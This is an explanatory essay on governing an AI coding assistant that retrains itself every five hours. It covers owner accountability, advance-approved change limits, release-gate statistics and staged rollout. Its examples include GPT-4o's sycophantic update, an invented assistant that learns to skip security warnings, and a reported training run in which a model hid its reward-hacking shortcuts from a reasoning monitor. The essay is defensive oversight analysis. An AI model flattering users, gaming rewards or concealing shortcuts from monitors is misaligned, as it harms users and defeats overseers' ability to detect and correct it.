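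### Whether naming someone changes what they do

A company could fill all these posts without changing how people behave. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experimental evidence and found that people think harder and more self-critically when they expect to explain a decision, but only under rather narrow conditions. Before they form an opinion, they must know that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience must be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached the decision. People who know the audience's views tend to say what it wants to hear, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend the commitment.

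By these standards, the head of product is a bad audience for the owner of a retraining loop, because everybody knows they want the loop to keep running. A better audience would be someone from the safety team who understands rewards and reviews randomly chosen past decisions.

Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion favours judging people by how they decide rather than by results. Later work, some of it by Tetlock, complicates this. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither during a ten-month tournament. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but the reasoning group was better at passing on useful knowledge to others.

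A forecaster finds out fairly often whether a forecast was right, but the owner of a loop may wait years for a serious failure, so the company can learn much less about the owner from outcomes. Suppose a careful owner has a 2% chance of a serious incident in any year and a careless owner has a 10% chance. After one year, 98% of careful owners and 90% of careless ones will have a clean record. Even after five years, about 90% of careful owners and 59% of careless ones still will. The company should therefore judge the owner's decisions in rare, serious cases by the reasoning behind them. It can judge by results where they are frequent, such as how quickly the owner responds to alarms.

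Britain has held the most senior people in its banks personally accountable since March 2016. They need a regulator's approval to take up their posts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. They must take reasonable steps to fulfil those responsibilities, so they are judged on their conduct rather than on results. For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA surveyed 140 firms and a number of individual senior managers. Around 95% of the firms and 94% of the managers reported a positive effect on behaviour.

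That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the managers were describing their own industry to the authority that supervises it. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey reached only 120 of the 1,500 or so firms in question. The lack of a comparison is a bigger problem than the small sample. No other country had several years' experience of a similar scheme, and British rules on bankers' pay had also changed since the crisis, so better behaviour could have had other causes. The PRA could not tell whether the regime had led to larger or more frequent pay cuts after failures.

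Reports of misconduct are just as hard to interpret. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*, a law firm's summary, counts 16 notifications about senior managers in about four and a half years, when approved managers held some 7,850 senior posts. That is one notification for roughly every 2,200 years of service. Senior bankers may have behaved very well, or their firms may have been reluctant to report them.

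Regulators still think the approach can work with more autonomous AI, though with adjustments. *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority led by its executive director Sheldon Mills, expects firms to delegate more financial decisions to AI. Slaughter and May (2026) quote its finding that the overall framework "remains sound", while Freshfields (2026) report that it expects the senior managers regime to come under increasing pressure. In an earlier speech, according to the blog Burning Cost (2026), Mills asked what "reasonable steps" now means for a senior manager and, in the blog's paraphrase, observed that existing rules assume models change infrequently. If a model changes every five hours, the approval for one version can hardly show that the manager responsible took reasonable steps. A record of what she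 monitored and how she responded would be more convincing.

Naming an owner can also make the people above the owner less careful. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher had groups of four people divide 20 points. One player could give everybody five, give himself and a second player nine each and the other two one each, or let the second player decide. Afterwards, one of the two who stood to lose could pay to reduce the others' earnings. When the second player made the unfair choice, most of the punishment fell on that player and little of it on the first player, who had delegated the decision. An executive who names an owner and then refuses her the staff she asks for could escape blame in the same way. The PRA's rule that a senior manager stays accountable after delegating helps prevent this, as does a written record of every refusal.

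People seem to show less restraint when they delegate to a machine, even when nobody else takes the blame. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Fewer than one in five stayed honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine and set its goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, which let them profit from a lie without having to ask for it. Far more stayed honest when they had to write out the machine's rules.

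A reward signal is a goal of this kind. The reward designer in the invented company was careless, not dishonest, and die rolls for small sums are very different from work at a software company. But he too could ask for fewer annoyed users without saying that this might mean fewer warnings. If he had been required to write "this change will discourage the assistant from showing any message that users dismiss, including security warnings", somebody would probably have objected. The owner should require a sentence like that for every change to the reward.

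### A role description for a five-hour loop

The role description below is for the invented coding assistant. It sets out who within the company answers for the assistant's behaviour, while the law determines what the company owes its customers. The response times and staffing are reasonable starting points, not figures from research.

The hardest clause to write is the one about overruling the owner. The owner does not really control the retraining loop if an executive can cancel a stop with a telephone call, but if nobody can ever restart the loop without her consent, her excessive caution could end the product. The solution is to make stops immediate and restarts slower, and to make whoever orders a restart answer for it.

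**Owner of the coding assistant's retraining loop**

1. Scope. The owner answers for how the assistant's behaviour changes through retraining, including changes that nobody intended. This covers the data, the reward, the release gate and how they combine. It also covers any version that the loop tailors to a particular customer, an option that Jackson and colleagues are exploring for Composer.

2. Powers. The owner can pause releases, restore an earlier version and block a change to the data, reward or gate without asking anyone. Only the owner can approve a change to the reward, after its designer has written down which behaviours it will discourage. Any engineer or support worker can pause releases, and nobody may penalise an honest mistake in doing so.

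3. Deputies. Three engineers share the on-call rota with the owner, one week in four each. Whoever is on call responds to an alarm within 30 minutes, well before the next update, and can restore an earlier version. A trained deputy can restart the loop or change the reward only when the owner is on leave.

4. Evidence. The owner receives the reward formula, a list of whose data the company excludes, a list of what the gate does not test, and a record of every test that someone overrode. A daily report shows how often the assistant warns, edits and asks questions, with separate figures for business customers. Support staff forward complaints about safety the same day.

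5. Time and pay. The company gives the owner no other job. Her pay does not depend on growth, user satisfaction or the number of incidents.

6. Handover. One named person holds the loop at all times. At each change of shift, the next person reads the notes on open problems and accepts the loop in the release system. If nobody accepts, releases pause automatically. A new permanent owner accepts the role in writing after reviewing the evidence in clause 4, and the previous owner or the chief technology officer holds it until then.

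7. Review. Each month a reviewer from the safety team picks several of the owner's decisions at random, including decisions to do nothing, and asks her to explain them. The reviewer reports to the board and not to the head of product.

8. Overruling. Nobody can cancel a pause or a return to an earlier version while the owner is investigating. If she still refuses to restart the loop after two working days, the chief technology officer can order a restart in writing, having read her reasons and the reviewer's opinion. The chief technology officer then answers for any harm of the kind the owner warned about. The same applies to a refusal to give her the staff, evidence or time that this description promises.

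## Approving limits in advance instead of each update

The owner of the coding assistant's loop can stop it and block changes to its data, reward or gate, but she does not have to review its 1,750 updates a year. The main alternative to signing off each update is to approve, before the loop starts, the kinds of change it may make and how large each may become. The release gate then passes any update within those limits. A change outside them, called a material change, waits for a person to decide.

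An owner who approves limits in advance answers for every update that stays within them, including those she never sees. If she lets the assistant lose half a point on a coding test, she has accepted that loss on whichever night it happens. Similarly, a doctor who writes a repeat prescription answers for every refill without seeing the patient each time, but only for the drug and dose on the form, and only until the form expires.

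### The American plan for medical devices

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device in the United States normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022 Congress made an exception for changes that follow a plan the agency has already authorised along with the device, which the agency calls a predetermined change control plan. In August 2025 the FDA reissued its guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replacing a December 2024 edition of the same title. Under the new edition, a plan should still have three parts, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

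The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. In the 2024 edition, FDA recommended a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Retraining on more patients to reduce false alarms could qualify. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to release updates and whether all devices will get the same update or each hospital will get its own. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

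The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release. Developers are not allowed to see the test data while they build the new version. The manufacturer compares that version with the original device and the last modified one, using pass marks it set in advance. If the version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

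The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then examines how the changes interact and what they do together. The invented company had nothing like this. An honest assessment would have examined the data lead's exclusion of business customers together with the reward designer's penalty for dismissed messages.

FDA accepts in principle that software may install updates without human involvement. The 2024 edition covers devices that change once a year and devices that adapt continuously, and in it FDA asks manufacturers to specify which changes are automatic. For automatic changes, FDA suggests limits on the range of possible updates and advises manufacturers to talk to the agency before applying. It warns that automatic updates add complexity and commits only to considering such plans case by case.

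One of the agency's hypothetical examples is a monitor in an intensive care unit that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms. The plan requires false alarms to fall significantly and the monitor's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, to stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the original catches 95% of emergencies and the margin is two points, so an update must catch at least 93%. The manufacturer tests an update on 1,000 recorded emergencies, and it catches 94%. With a sample of that size, the true figure could easily be a point and a half higher or lower. It might be 92.5%, so the update fails. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, because the manufacturer has to show that the new version is not unacceptably worse. Composer's gate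 instead looks for significant regressions, so it appears to let an update pass unless the tests reveal a problem.

In a second version of the example, retraining unexpectedly lets the monitor predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must submit a new application to market that ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The same rule would suit a retraining loop, because an unplanned improvement is still a material change and somebody should find out why it happened.

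A manufacturer cannot easily loosen its limits when an update does not meet them, because most changes to the plan also need a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan generally breaks federal law, and the agency can seize the product or seek a court order.

The plan has a short record, however. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in December 2024 that a plan takes substantial work before it brings any benefit, and that manufacturers could not yet tell how many changes, or which kinds, a plan could cover. According to Healthcare Dive, an FDA official said in late 2024 that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device. At that point, the plan was a well-designed control for occasional retraining but had not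 yet been used for a device that keeps learning on its own.

Other countries are adopting the idea anyway. An international group of regulators published IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) on 6 August (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The document keeps the three parts and requires changes to be "focused and bounded". It also calls for a mechanism to prevent any change that misses its pass mark from going into use. For a retraining loop, that would mean a release check that engineers cannot quietly override.

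### Europe and Canada

The EU's AI Act reaches a similar result through its definition of "substantial modification". Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must put them through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before selling them and again after any substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), as adopted in 2024, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts.

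Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act allows advance approval of changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes are not substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. A recruitment tool could therefore retrain every night without a new assessment, provided its documentation described what retraining could change. The Act requires a detailed description but sets no maximum size for a change. For most stand-alone systems, including recruitment tools, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to approve the limits.

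These duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. The law was published on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. Systems already on the market by then stay outside most of these rules until their design changes significantly. If such a system retrains itself, whether the rules apply may therefore depend on when many small updates add up to a significant change. An ordinary coding assistant would probably not be high-risk.

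*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's regulator of banks and insurers (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027. During the consultation, companies asked how they could meet a requirement to approve modifications to a model that is always changing. OSFI replied that they should set their own criteria for deciding when a self-learning model has materially changed.

Much depends on those criteria. The guideline lists changes to a model's parameters, which include its weights, among the events that should prompt a review, and every update changes the weights. Read literally, it would require 1,750 reviews a year for a model that updates every five hours. But a bank with very loose criteria could let its model change a great deal between scheduled reviews. OSFI does ask for thresholds, closer attention to models that reset their own parameters, and approval at a level of authority suited to the risk. It also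 expects companies to keep a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback, which a retraining loop needs anyway.

| Scheme | Who writes the limits | Who approves them | What a change outside them requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's plan | Manufacturer | FDA | Usually a new application |
| EU AI Act | Provider | Usually the provider | A new assessment, if the change is substantial |
| OSFI's guideline | Bank or insurer | Its own approver | Internal review and approval |

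The FDA's scheme is the strictest because somebody without a stake in the product approves the limits. A company outside medicine can copy part of this. In the invented company, the owner could tighten a limit on her own at any time, but would need the safety reviewer's written opinion before loosening one. She would still sign the limits and be responsible for them. A dated, signed document would also help an injured customer, because it can be hard to prove what caused a harm. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) lists continuous learning among the features of AI that make this difficult.

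### What software teams have learned about approval

Software companies faced a similar choice before they had retraining loops. As they moved from a few releases a year to several a day, many kept a change advisory board, a group outside the development team that approves each significant release. DORA, a research group now part of Google, has surveyed software teams about such practices for more than a decade.

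In the book *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that teams needing approval from an outside manager or board released less often, took longer to deliver a change and recovered more slowly from failures. Outside approval was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. DORA's 2019 report also found no evidence linking formal approval to fewer failures. The researchers recommended review by a colleague on the team and automated tests.

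This is a reason to doubt that a board would make a retraining loop safer, but a survey cannot show how a board affects the team that has it. Suppose some teams have a failure rate of 20%, introduce a board because of it, and bring the rate down to 15%. Other teams have always had a rate of 15% and never needed a board. A survey would find no difference between the two groups, even though every board worked. The respondents also estimate their own failure rates, and they mostly count releases that visibly break something, which leaves out an assistant that gradually stops warning people. A rare disaster would not show up in a failure rate either, although preventing one might be the best reason to have a board.

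Google's engineers have a method that is closer to approved limits, which *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) calls an error budget. A service has a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly, and the remaining 0.1% is the amount of failure allowed. Developers may release as often as they like until the budget is used up, and then they stop releasing and work on reliability. They no longer have to argue about every release with the people who keep the service running, because both groups have agreed on the target beforehand.

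Suppose the coding assistant makes 10 million tool calls a month and its owner accepts that 1% may fail, which gives a monthly budget of 100,000 failures. At the normal failure rate of 0.5%, about 1,670 calls fail each day. After ten days, an update introduces a habit like the one Composer learned, of making broken calls on difficult tasks, and the failure rate rises to 5%. About 16,700 calls now fail each day, so the remaining budget of 83,300 runs out in five days and the loop stops.

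An error budget counts failures that users have already suffered, so it suits faults that are common and easy to fix. Five days of broken tool calls is tolerable, for example. For serious harms, such as five days of leaked customer records, the owner needs a limit that applies before release.

In March 2026 Amazon reportedly went back to having individuals approve changes. Its shopping site had suffered four serious incidents in a week, including one that lasted six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which relayed reporting by the *Financial Times*, cited a briefing note that described a trend of incidents with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, based on the same reporting, described a new rule requiring junior and mid-level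 engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It acknowledged that one incident involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, but said that no incident involved code written by AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that in internal documents obtained by CNBC, Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. After an earlier incident at its cloud business, Amazon announced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Whether it introduced a general sign-off rule therefore remains disputed, but it seems to have added checks where a mistake could do the most damage.

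That principle is sensible for a retraining loop too, though senior engineers would have much less to work with. They can read and question the altered lines in an ordinary code change, but a model update slightly changes millions or billions of numbers, and no engineer can tell by reading them that the assistant will stop giving warnings. Limits on a loop therefore have to be limits on measured behaviour, and the measurements can go wrong in several ways.

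### Small losses that add up

Suppose the gate compares each update with the version before it and rejects any that loses more than 0.5 points on a coding test. An update that loses 0.1 points passes. So does the next, which loses another 0.1, and so does every one after that. At one update every five hours, ten days bring 48 updates and a total loss of

48 × 0.1 = 4.8 points

This is nearly ten times the loss the owner thought she had allowed, although every update stayed within the limit. Britain's SS1/23 principles warn banks about the same accumulation.

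The remedy is to compare each update with a reference model, a fixed version that people have fully reviewed. The fifth update scores 0.5 points below the reference model and still passes, but the sixth scores 0.6 points below it and the gate stops it, 30 hours after the decline began.

The gate should also keep the comparison with the previous version, as FDA recommends for medical devices. Suppose the assistant has gained three points since its last full review, and then an update loses two of them. It is still a point better than the reference model, so only the comparison with the previous version would show that the update went badly wrong.

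Replacing the reference model can let small losses add up again. If engineers adopt the current version as the new reference every month, and allow it half a point of loss each time, the assistant can lose six points in a year without breaking a rule. Each new reference model therefore needs a full review and the owner's signature, and she should see the total change since the first reference model.

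These calculations treat test scores as exact, which they aren't. If a model solves about 70% of tasks and each test draws 1,000 fresh ones, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.4 points. With that test, a limit of half a point would stop good and bad updates almost at random. Reducing the typical error to a quarter of a point would take more than 30,000 tasks. Fewer are needed if both versions run on the same tasks, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. An owner should still find out how much the score varies for an unchanged model before signing a limit.

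### Tests that stop good updates

A gate with many tests will reject updates that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose it has 20 independent tests, and each wrongly fails a good update 1% of the time. The chance that a good update fails at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

If all 1,750 updates in a year were good, the gate would still stop about 320 of them (18%), or six a week. Real tests overlap, so the true share would be between 1% and 18%.

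Losing those updates does little harm in itself, but frequent false alarms encourage practical drift. A common shortcut is to rerun a failed test until it passes. If a test catches a certain fault 80% of the time, an update with that fault has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt and a 49% chance (1 − 0.8^3) of passing at least once in three attempts.

Instead, the company could decide in advance that a failed test gets one repeat, on fresh prompts, and that a second failure is final. A good update would then be rejected only if it failed the same test twice, which would happen to about 0.2% of updates, or three or four a year. But the test would catch the fault only 64% of the time, because it would have to catch it twice. That may be reasonable for a test of style but not for a test of whether the assistant leaks passwords. The owner should make this choice for each test, since it determines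 which mistakes she will accept.

### Harms too rare to see

The opposite problem is a test that passes everything. Suppose an update doubles the rate of a serious harm, from 1 in 10,000 responses to 2 in 10,000. At 400 million requests a day, the volume Cursor reports for Tab, that adds 40,000 harmful responses a day. If the gate runs 5,000 test prompts, the old version will produce 0.5 harmful responses on average and the new version 1, a difference too small for the gate to detect reliably.

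| Harmful responses in 5,000 | Old version (1 in 10,000) | New version (2 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% |
| One | 30% | 37% |
| Two or more | 9% | 26% |

If the gate rejects any version with two or more harmful responses, it misses the doubling about three times in four and also rejects 9% of unchanged versions. No other threshold does much better. Even finding no harmful responses in 5,000 would, with 95% confidence, rule out only rates above about 6 in 10,000.

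In a test of 100,000 prompts, the old version would give 10 harmful responses on average and the new version 20. A gate that blocks any version with 16 or more would catch the doubling about 84% of the time and wrongly block about 5% of unchanged versions. The company could also reach 100,000 prompts by adding up results from 20 successive updates, as long as each used fresh prompts. But that takes about four days, during which users would have the harmful version.

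A person or another AI model also has to identify the harmful responses. Suppose a model does this and wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 1,000. It would raise about 100 false flags in 100,000 responses, bringing the totals to roughly 110 for the old version and 120 for the new. Chance alone moves such totals by about 10, which hides the difference again. People could check each flagged response, but if each check took a minute, this would take about nine hours a day at the five-hour pace.

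It is better to test where the harm is likely. Suppose it occurs only in response to requests for login code, which make up one request in 1,000, and the harm rate among those requests has risen from 10% to 20%. A set of 200 login requests would produce about 20 harmful responses before the update and 40 after it, a difference the gate would rarely miss. Those 200 prompts would reveal the increase more reliably than 100,000 chosen at random, but somebody has to know to test login code.

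### Limits for the coding assistant

The invented company's first version of the limits could fit on one page. The figures below are starting points that the owner would adjust once she knew how much each measurement varies by chance.

| What may change | Limit, compared with the reference model |
|---|---|
| Wording and length of replies | No fixed limit |
| Coding test score | At most 0.5 points lower |
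| Share of requests in which the assistant edits code | Within 3 percentage points |
| Warnings before it deletes a security check | At most 2 percentage points fewer |
| Tools, sources of training data, reward formula | No change without the owner's approval |
| Age of the approval | 30 days, then the loop pauses until someone renews it |

The limit in the third row would have caught Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits. The last row matters because the company based the other limits on what it knew when it wrote them. Thirty days is long enough for 144 updates. Before signing again, the owner can read the month's complaints, check which tests engineers overrode, and add any missing limits.

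If the gate releases an update that crosses a limit, somebody built or ran the gate badly, and the owner has to find out who and why. The owner is herself responsible when an update stays within every limit but does harm that the limits plainly allowed, because she approved those limits.

### Behaviour nobody thought to measure

Limits approved in advance cover only behaviour that someone thought to measure. The table has a row about warnings because the leak in the invented example has already happened. Before the leak, the gate author would have had no more reason to set a limit on warnings than to test for them. Similarly, nobody would have set a limit on advice to rob banks for a model being trained on car maintenance. A signed page of limits might even make matters worse if people took it as proof that someone had considered everything.

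Approving each update has the same weakness, because a reviewer also looks only for the problems that occur to them, and has two hours to do it. This is a good argument against bringing back individual approval, but it doesn't protect the customer.

A better reply is to treat the limits as a list of permissions. The loop may change what is on the page, and everything else should stay as it was in the reference model. To enforce this, the company needs a way to find changes without naming them first. It can run the reference model and the current version on the same requests and measure how differently they respond. For a request s, a standard measure is

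D(s) = Σ π_new(a | s) log [ π_new(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

Here π_new(a | s) and π_ref(a | s) are the probabilities that the current version and the reference model produce response a, and the sum runs over all possible responses. D(s) is zero when the two behave identically and grows as they diverge. Developers often use the average of D(s) during reinforcement learning to stop a model from moving too far from where it started.

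However, the lost warnings would barely change the average. Suppose the assistant is about to delete a security check in 1 request in 10,000, and the chance that it gives a warning has fallen from 98% to 2%. If we count only whether it warns or not, D is about 3.7 for those requests, but they add only 0.0004 to the average. A trivial change in every reply, such as using two greetings equally often instead of 60% and 40% of the time, adds 0.02, about fifty times as much.

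The company should therefore sort the requests by D and have a person read the responses to those at the top. In a sample of 100,000 requests, about ten would involve deleting a security check, and they would probably rank high. Reading 200 pairs of responses at a minute each takes a little over three hours, which is feasible once a week. Even if the reader had not thought of warnings beforehand, she could notice that the old version gave one and the new version did not, and wonder why.

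This method can miss dangerous changes too. Harmless rewording can also produce large differences, especially in long answers, and could crowd the important cases off the list. The sample must include the people who might be harmed, which is difficult here because the contracts keep business customers' sessions out of the training data and may also forbid using them for this check. The company would have to write test requests that resemble those customers' requests. A harm that appears in one request in a million would usually be missing from the sample. A reader can also see a change without recognising that it is dangerous.

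The comparison changes what the owner can fairly claim not to have known. If she signs a list of limits and never checks for anything else, the disappearance of the warnings is a failure of her oversight, because a few hours of reading would probably have revealed it. If she has someone read the largest differences every week and a harm still gets through, she must explain it and extend the limits, but she may have done everything anyone could reasonably ask of her.

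## Detecting a bad update, reversing it and tracing its cause

When a harmful change gets past both the release gate and the weekly reading, the owner has to notice it, stop it from spreading, reverse it and find out why it happened. Nobody can fairly decide who should answer for the change until those steps are done. OpenAI went through most of them in public in spring 2025, after its staff approved an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flatter users.

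### How OpenAI approved a flattering model

The fullest explanation is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please people at the expense of honesty. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

To build an update, OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to training separately, then combine them in a single model. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update included changes to how the company used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

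A new signal can weaken an old one even if nobody touches the old one. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.2 more than a flattering one, while each of two new signals gives the flattering answer 0.4 more. If w is the new signals' combined share of the reward, the honest answer leads by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w

With only one new signal, at a share of 0.2, the honest answer still scores 0.08 higher than the flattering one. With both signals, their combined share w is 0.4, and the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher. An engineer who tested each signal separately would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI likewise reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

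In review, the combined model did well on most automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's specification for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Some experts felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, and OpenAI released it despite their concerns.

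OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days, when, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A retraining loop running at Cursor's fastest pace would have released 24 updates in that time.

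OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and its experts spent significant time with each one, so haste does not explain the mistake. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, argues that the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over those experts. That seems right, but a vague feeling is hard to act on, especially if testers also feel uneasy about versions that turn out well. Without cancelling the release, OpenAI could have delayed it for a few days, asked the uneasy testers for examples and turned those examples into a test.

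### When training damages the monitor

OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem, while staff watched early usage and users complained. The ratings were little help because people often enjoy flattery. An owner therefore needs some measures that do not depend on whether users are pleased. Google found that training can make those measures unreliable too.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share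 of shortcuts that the model's reasoning left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that the number rose by the same 26%, to 1,260. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, but an owner who only counted hacking words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This was a small run and not part of any model Google released, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a product. The direction is unsurprising, though, because the model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

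The invented company could make the same mistake. Suppose an engineer notices the assistant reasoning that it should skip warnings because users dislike them, and adds a penalty for such thoughts. The assistant may stop expressing the thoughts but still skip the warnings. The owner should keep at least one measure out of the reward, such as a count of deleted security checks in the finished code. If the monitor's count falls sharply and that measure does not, she should suspect that the monitor is no longer catching the behaviour.

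### Stopping first and diagnosing later

Noticing a problem is often much quicker than finding the automatic process that causes it. An outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, was an example. The fault lay in a file for a machine-learning model that judges whether a visitor is a person or a bot. An automated system regenerated the file every five minutes and sent it across the whole network, but the model's weights did not change, so this was not retraining.

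The file lists the features (traits of a request) that the model uses. A change to database permissions made the query that builds the file return duplicates, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The software that routes traffic could accept at most 200, so it crashed. Cloudflare (2025) published a timeline of the incident.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
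| 11:28 | Customers' visitors see the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the fault |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop generating and distributing new files |
| 14:30 | A good file is in place and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Detection took three minutes, and the main repair took six minutes once the engineers had stopped the process. In the nearly three hours between, the system generated about 35 files. Some of these were good, because engineers were changing the database gradually and the result depended on which part of it ran the query. The network therefore kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on separate systems, also happened to go down, making an attack seem more likely.

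Pausing updates at 11:35, when staff opened an incident call, would have kept the network on one file. If that file was good, most of the trouble would have ended. Otherwise the errors would at least have become constant, and engineers might have doubted the attack theory sooner. But a pause would have been hard to justify at the time, because staff thought they were under attack and the file exists to keep up with attackers. The coding assistant's owner, however, can make it a rule to pause releases at the start of any unexplained incident, because going a few hours without an update does almost no harm.

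Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people. A bad model update is more likely to fail in this way, since the model keeps running but gives wrong answers, and an alarm that watches for crashes would miss it.

Cloudflare promised to add more switches for turning off features across its network, and to check its own generated files as carefully as files from customers. The equivalent for a retraining loop is to keep users on their current version whenever an update fails the gate or the gate itself breaks. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring service, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December. Cloudflare traced that one to an old bug that surfaced when engineers first used a kill switch on a particular type of rule. This is another reason for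 the owner of a retraining loop to test its stop button on an ordinary working day.

### Staged release and automatic stop rules

Cloudflare's bad files reached the whole network within minutes. In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small share of users first and extends it to others only if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose a product answers 400 million requests a day, and a bad update causes harm in 1 request in 100,000. One in ten people harmed complains, and the company recognises a pattern after 20 complaints, then needs a day to investigate and reverse the update.

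| | Everyone at once | 1% of users first |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses per day | 4,000 | 40 |
| Time until 20 complaints | About an hour | 5 days |
| Harm before the pattern is clear | 200 | 200 |
| Harm during the day of repair | 4,000 | 40 |
| Total | 4,200 | 240 |

The staged release exposes far fewer people while the company responds, but it does not reduce the harm needed to reveal the problem. Detection also takes longer. A five-hour loop produces 24 updates during those five days, so no single version stays in use long enough to collect 20 complaints.

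One solution is to run the fast loop for a small group of users and give everyone else one version a week, after a fuller review. It would then be practical for someone to sign off on each version most users receive, because there would be only 52 a year. The loop would learn more slowly, because it would train on a small part of the traffic. The small group must also include the kinds of people an update might hurt. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to let volunteers test some updates early, but people who volunteer to try new software may differ from those who turn to a chatbot in distress.

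Staged release works best with automatic rules that stop the release when a measurement from live use crosses a set limit. The invented company could start with these rules.

| What happens in live use | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| The share of requests with an edit leaves its approved range | Pause releases and alert whoever is on call |
| The daily rate of warnings before deleting a security check falls 10 points below the reference model's | Restore the last version that met the limit |
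| Customers make three similar safety complaints in a day | Pause releases and alert whoever is on call |
| Logs stop arriving, or the pipeline suddenly discards more data | Pause releases and alert whoever is on call |

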